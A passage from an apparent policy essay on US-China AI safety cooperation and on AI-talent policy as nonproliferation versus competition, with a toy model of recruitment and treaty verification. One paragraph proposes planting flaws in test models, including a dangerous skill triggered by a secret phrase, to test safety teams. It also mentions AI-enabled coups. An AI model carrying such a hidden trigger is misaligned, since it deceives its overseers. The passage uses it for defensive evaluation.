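The US and China have begun something closer to the lab-to-lab model, though officials are leading it. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, the two governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that they would also use the dialogue to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

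Bucknall and colleagues assessed which subjects rivals could safely work on together by looking for four dangers: making frontier models more capable, helping the rival more than oneself, exposing secrets, and giving the rival a chance to sabotage shared tools. They judged common procedures and research on verification (ways to check a claim, such as how many chips a developer used) to be the least difficult, and testing methods and shared infrastructure to be harder. By that standard, the alert channel is a good start because it mostly needs an agreed definition of an incident, while Bessent's plan to share testing methods needs more care.

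A good example of sharing safety technology comes from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapon worked.

AI methods are rarely so easy to separate, but a government could test each one before sharing it by applying it to an open-weight model and seeing whether the model's scores on ordinary tasks go up. A definition of an incident would obviously pass, while a technique for getting the best performance out of a model would probably fail. The test would miss some methods that become useful for capabilities only later or at a larger scale, as training on human feedback did.

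Each government would presumably pay its own staff, as in 1994, so suspicion is likely to be a greater obstacle than money. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials have defended the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may win support in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to send people who know very little.

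The dialogue could also fail if it never reaches the engineers. The first AI talks took place within trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade officials can agree to set up a hotline, but only people who run frontier models can explain to each other how a test went wrong. The Russian and American laboratories made most of their progress after their own scientists chose the problems.

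### How to tell whether it worked

A fund for AI experts should track where people end up, whereas the programmes for Soviet scientists counted the people they paid. Before making any grants, the fund would publish a list of the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as joining a sanctioned programme or founding a new frontier developer. It would then rank the applicants, pay those above a cut-off, and follow the people just above and just below it for three years. Ganguli used this kind of comparison to measure the effect of the Soros grants on scientists. The fund would succeed if clearly fewer of the people just above the cut-off had a listed outcome than of those just below it.

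A small fund could not show this. If grants halved the share from 5% to 2.5%, the fund would need about 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 100 in each, it would expect five cases in one group and two or three in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The managers of a fund for 100 people would have to justify it as insurance, and they should admit that from the start.

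Joint safety work is easier to measure. Before an exchange, outsiders could hide ten flaws in a set of test models and ask the visiting team to find them. One flaw might be a dangerous skill that appears only after a secret phrase. Some months after the exchange, the outsiders would repeat the test with new flaws. If the team found two the first time and seven the second, it probably learned something useful.

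## Can one talent policy serve both nonproliferation and national competition?

The United States and China both want more of the world's best AI researchers, and each would prefer that fewer other countries could build dangerous AI. Whether one policy can serve both goals depends on where a country recruits and how its rivals respond. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

### Two leaders and three followers

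Countries A and B lead, and each is 24 months from being able to build a dangerous AI system. Three followers are further away, with C at 34 months, D at 48 and E at 60. Policies move experts between these countries, and three scales record the effect:

- The leader's margin is the number of months by which A is ready before B.
- The number of capable actors is how many of the five countries are ready within 36 months.
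- The pressure to hurry is the amount of safety work the leaders skip. Making the system safe takes 30 months of work, starting today, but each leader would rather skip some of it than finish second. Whoever is ahead therefore works on safety only until the other leader is ready.

When one leader hires a group of experts from the other, it learns methods it lacked and is ready three months sooner. The other leader loses only one month, because the colleagues who stay know the same methods. Losing a group to A delays C by four months, because C's team is much smaller, but A gains only one month, because C knows little that A doesn't. The starting numbers assume that a few experts move between all these countries anyway. If the leaders stop this, each leader needs two more months and C needs three more.

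| Policy | A ready | B ready | C ready | A's margin | Capable actors | Safety work skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | Month 24 | Month 24 | Month 34 | 0 | 3 | 6 months |
| A recruits from C | Month 23 | Month 24 | Month 38 | 1 month | 2 | 6 months |
| A recruits from B, which does not respond | Month 21 | Month 25 | Month 34 | 4 months | 3 | 5 months |
| A and B recruit from each other | Month 22 | Month 22 | Month 34 | 0 | 3 | 8 months |
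| A and B both restrict movement | Month 26 | Month 26 | Month 37 | 0 | 2 | 4 months |
| The same, but safety work takes 33 months | Month 26 | Month 26 | Month 37 | 0 | 2 | 7 months |

Recruiting from C serves both national competition and nonproliferation, because A gains a little and C drops out of the group that will be ready within three years. It stops serving both goals if C can train replacements quickly, because C might then lose only one month and still be ready in time. The same is true if the recruits later go home with A's methods, as Abdul Qadeer Khan did with centrifuge technology.

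The two goals conflict over recruiting from B. Han reports in *US should 'steal' China's best AI talent to keep pace, Senate hears* that Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told a Senate hearing just after DeepSeek's rise in January 2025, "Let's steal their best engineers." In the model, recruiting from B works well at first. A gets a four-month margin, and the pressure eases slightly because A can now work on safety until month 25. A country can use a lead to work on safety, which is a serious argument for racing.

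But B still has its methods, and it can hire from A in return. If it does, both leaders are ready two months earlier than if neither had recruited, and neither has a lead. They then skip eight months of safety work instead of six. Recruitment already runs in both directions. Within a year, Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and lost Yao Xingcheng to another American company.

Restricting movement looks best for nonproliferation, as long as it doesn't slow safety research. The safety work skipped equals the time that safety work takes minus the time until the slower leader is ready. Restrictions therefore reduce the amount skipped only if they delay the slower leader by more than they delay safety research, and nobody has measured either delay. In this example, restrictions do more harm than good if they slow safety work by more than two months.

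Restrictions may also stop the wrong people. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, named only as Li, who expects famous researchers and founders to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers find it harder to do so. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. If Li is right, restrictions would cut a lot of ordinary contact between the two countries but let through many of the people who could help a follower most.

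### What the published strategies want

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, who studied DeepSeek's staff, want the United States to compete. In their 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, they write that the country must earn the advantage of its research institutions instead of assuming it. An earlier Hoover brief argues that export controls and spending on computing can't fully meet the challenge. It calls for better science and mathematics education and more effort to attract and keep foreign researchers.

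Some evidence suggests that the people America loses are valuable. The 80 DeepSeek authors who have ever had an American affiliation average 4,108 citations each, more than any other group at the company. This average may be too high, because the catalogue it comes from can credit one researcher with the citations of another who has the same name.

Johnston and Zegart are concerned with the margin. Most of their recommendations would leave the number of capable countries unchanged, although training more Americans at least improves the margin without inviting a response by taking people from B.

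Hendrycks and colleagues combine nonproliferation and competition by applying them to different opponents. They want governments to guard against terrorists and small pariah states by tracking AI chips, protecting model weights and agreeing not to release models with the skills of an expert virologist. They rely on deterrence against China. They expect any state that tries to dominate the world through AI to face sabotage by its rivals, from hacking to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

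*Superintelligence Strategy* places recruitment under competitiveness, the third part of its plan. It calls for a reliable immigration route for AI scientists, separate from the dispute over America's southern border, and cites a survey in which 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties. The paper also calls it "implausible" for companies to keep their secrets from a superpower. Trying would take years, and the companies would lose much of their foreign staff, so the paper settles for security that stops terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

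Deterrence and recruitment can conflict. Suppose that B sabotages A's project whenever B falls four months behind. Recruiting from B would put B that far behind and provoke an attack. Recruiting from C would not, because it would put A only one month ahead of B. If deterrence works as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, it gives the leaders a reason to recruit from followers rather than from each other.

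Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly how far the other has progressed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage and inspections to provide this information, and researchers who change countries are another source. But in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a government that learns its rival is close behind will slow down for fear of sabotage, but in the race model it cuts safety to stay ahead.

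*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers what would help a single American project stay ahead long enough to be careful. It lists immigration to "consolidate AI talent" as an open question, along with a lighter rule requiring the project's staff to report foreign travel. It treats this lead as a means to safety, which makes sense only if B can't quickly catch up.

Chinese policy treats experts as a security asset to be both recruited and guarded. The Straits Times reports that China has made recruiting leading scientists a national priority and plans a new immigration system for people with high-technology skills. Beijing also regards its leading AI engineers as strategic assets, according to a Bloomberg report carried by InternetUA. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists protecting "national sovereignty, security and development interests" among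 the aims of the exit and entry rules that took effect in September. The law firm CMS notes in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* that the rules also cover foreigners on China's sanctions lists. GRICI, a Japanese institute that studies China, calls the change a move to "security-bounded mobility".

If this policy succeeds, B recruits from A but A can't recruit from B, so B gets the four-month margin. The policy would then serve national competition well, but it would limit proliferation only incidentally. Its stated test is harm to China's interests, and helping a friendly country build a dangerous system might not count as harm.

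Others think open exchange makes AI safer. In October 2023, Mozilla published a statement, signed by many researchers, arguing that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The statement was mostly about models, but the same reasoning applies to people who move between laboratories and notice each other's mistakes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a lead is hard to keep anyway, because researchers who change jobs soon spread important insights to other institutions and countries.

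Suppose that open exchange cuts the safety work from 30 months to 26 and brings A and B forward to month 23, C to month 29 and D to month 36. The leaders then skip only three months of safety work, less than under any policy in the table, but four countries are ready within three years. Openness is therefore a good policy if the main fear is a careless leader, but not if it is the fourth country. Some supporters of openness have a different aim. In a 2025 conversation recorded by the Hoover Institution, Zegart and the China scholar Elizabeth Economy discussed more open research as a way for America to compete.

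### Objections to treating experts as a proliferation problem

*Concentration of power.* Recruiting from followers gathers experts in a few companies in two countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* describes a feedback loop in which companies with talent attract more funding and then more talent. This concentration could also become a political danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group in control of very capable AI could seize power because it would no longer need many people to cooperate.

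One reply is that nonproliferation always leaves the capability with somebody, and governments can inspect four companies more easily than forty. That argument holds only if governments do inspect them. Staff can also check a company by refusing work, resigning or speaking in public. Recruitment leaves them free to do all three, but exit controls and bans on changing employers take away some of that freedom. Leading countries could also compensate those behind them, just as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology.

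There is no agreed list of dangerous AI knowledge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, illustrates how broad such a list might have to be. It restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that avoid monitored data centres, and more efficient AI chips. It permits research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general abilities. But a method that makes medical models cheaper to train may well do the same for general ones. An international body would redraw the list as the field changed, so researchers could not be sure that a job they accepted this year would still be legal the next.

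Governments could agree on something narrower, such as the ban on releasing virologist-level models that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, without settling what else is dangerous. They can recruit someone from C without a list of what is dangerous, but they need one before they can fairly punish a person for sharing what they know.

Governments can disguise national rivalry as nonproliferation. China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus after an export-control review, though the sale would not have created a new frontier developer. In 2022, the United States limited Americans' work in Chinese chip plants, using legal powers meant mainly for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. Scher warns that governments could also misuse checks on AI research for political repression.

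A talent measure can serve nonproliferation even if the government adopting it also wants a competitive advantage. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that the nuclear powers had selfish reasons to keep others from getting the bomb, yet even rivals cooperated to prevent it. A useful test is whether a government would still want the measure if it left the country's lead over its rivals unchanged. A government that tries to stop a rival from recruiting while it continues to recruit from that rival would probably fail this test.

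*Countries that train their own experts.* Recruiting a country's experts works best as nonproliferation when that country has a small team and few graduates, which isn't true of China. If nobody with an American affiliation had joined DeepSeek, the company would still have had 70% of the authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, though the other 30% may have contributed a disproportionate share of the work.

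AI may make talent policy less effective even against small countries. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos compare the cost of new ideas in cryptography. Six experts at $20,000 a month each cost $1.44 million a year and might produce one promising idea. AI agents can generate and test a thousand algorithms for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, an AI-generated idea costs 30 cents, so it could be almost five million times less likely to succeed than the experts' idea and still be equally good value. The comparison holds only where checking an answer costs little. Testing a new training method at scale takes many chips, so frontier AI experts will probably keep their value for longer than these figures suggest.

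### What an agreement between rivals would need

If A and B care only about their margin, they have no reason to agree to stop recruiting from each other. The margin is zero whether both recruit or neither does, and either could gain four months by recruiting alone. If neither recruits, the only benefit is that both skip less safety work. An agreement would therefore last only if both governments valued the time for safety work and each could detect a breach and respond before the other gained much from it.

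American companies can't simply agree not to hire each other's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google, Intel and others end agreements not to approach each other's employees, and in 2015 four companies settled the employees' claims for $415 million. A no-hire agreement between the United States and China would have to come from their governments, and Congress would probably need to pass a law to enforce it. To respect the right to leave, the agreement should bind employers and let researchers resign, travel and claim asylum. It would still lower some people's pay, and they would have good reason to object.

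Officials could keep track of frontier AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Their draft treaty would let inspectors monitor where such researchers work, and they cite the science center in Moscow as a precedent. That precedent is weak because the State Department had no formal way of knowing what the center's grant holders did during the part of the year when they weren't working on their grants.

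The other side could also use a list of key researchers to choose whom to recruit or threaten. A neutral body could hold both countries' lists. Companies would submit the name of each new recruit, and the body would reveal only whether the agreement covered that person. The rules would have to apply to consultants and foreign subsidiaries too. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

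The two governments could instead agree on safety staff. Each might require its companies to keep a minimum number of experienced people with the power to delay a release. Companies could evade this by renaming existing jobs, so inspectors would need to see whether managers had ever acted on a safety team's objection. Scher describes several ways to check what happens inside a company:

- At least five employees from different divisions could sign regular statements that the company is keeping the rules. This is cheap, but would not stop a skilled cheat.
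- Foreign auditors could work at the company full time. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.
- Inspectors could interview researchers with an official from the researcher's own government present. That might prevent abuse, but would also make it harder to report that government.
- Whistleblowers could receive money. The US financial regulator pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

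The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. China's travel rules would weaken that offer, since a researcher can hardly rely on asylum if their spouse and children need official permission to leave. Unless China exempted these families, the United States would have little reason to trust reports from inside Chinese companies.

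The treaty also allows up to 20 inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, at 24 hours' notice. But its executive council must approve each one by consensus, so an accused country with a seat on the council could block an inspection of itself. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse such an inspection, although no member has ever requested one.

The United States and China could more easily agree about third parties. They could promise to warn each other when a terrorist group or a sanctioned state tried to recruit an AI expert, and to stop their own companies from helping it. Neither would give up any advantage over the other, so neither would have much reason to cheat. But each would have to reveal something about which of its experts foreign recruiters had approached, and might worry that the other would try to recruit them next.
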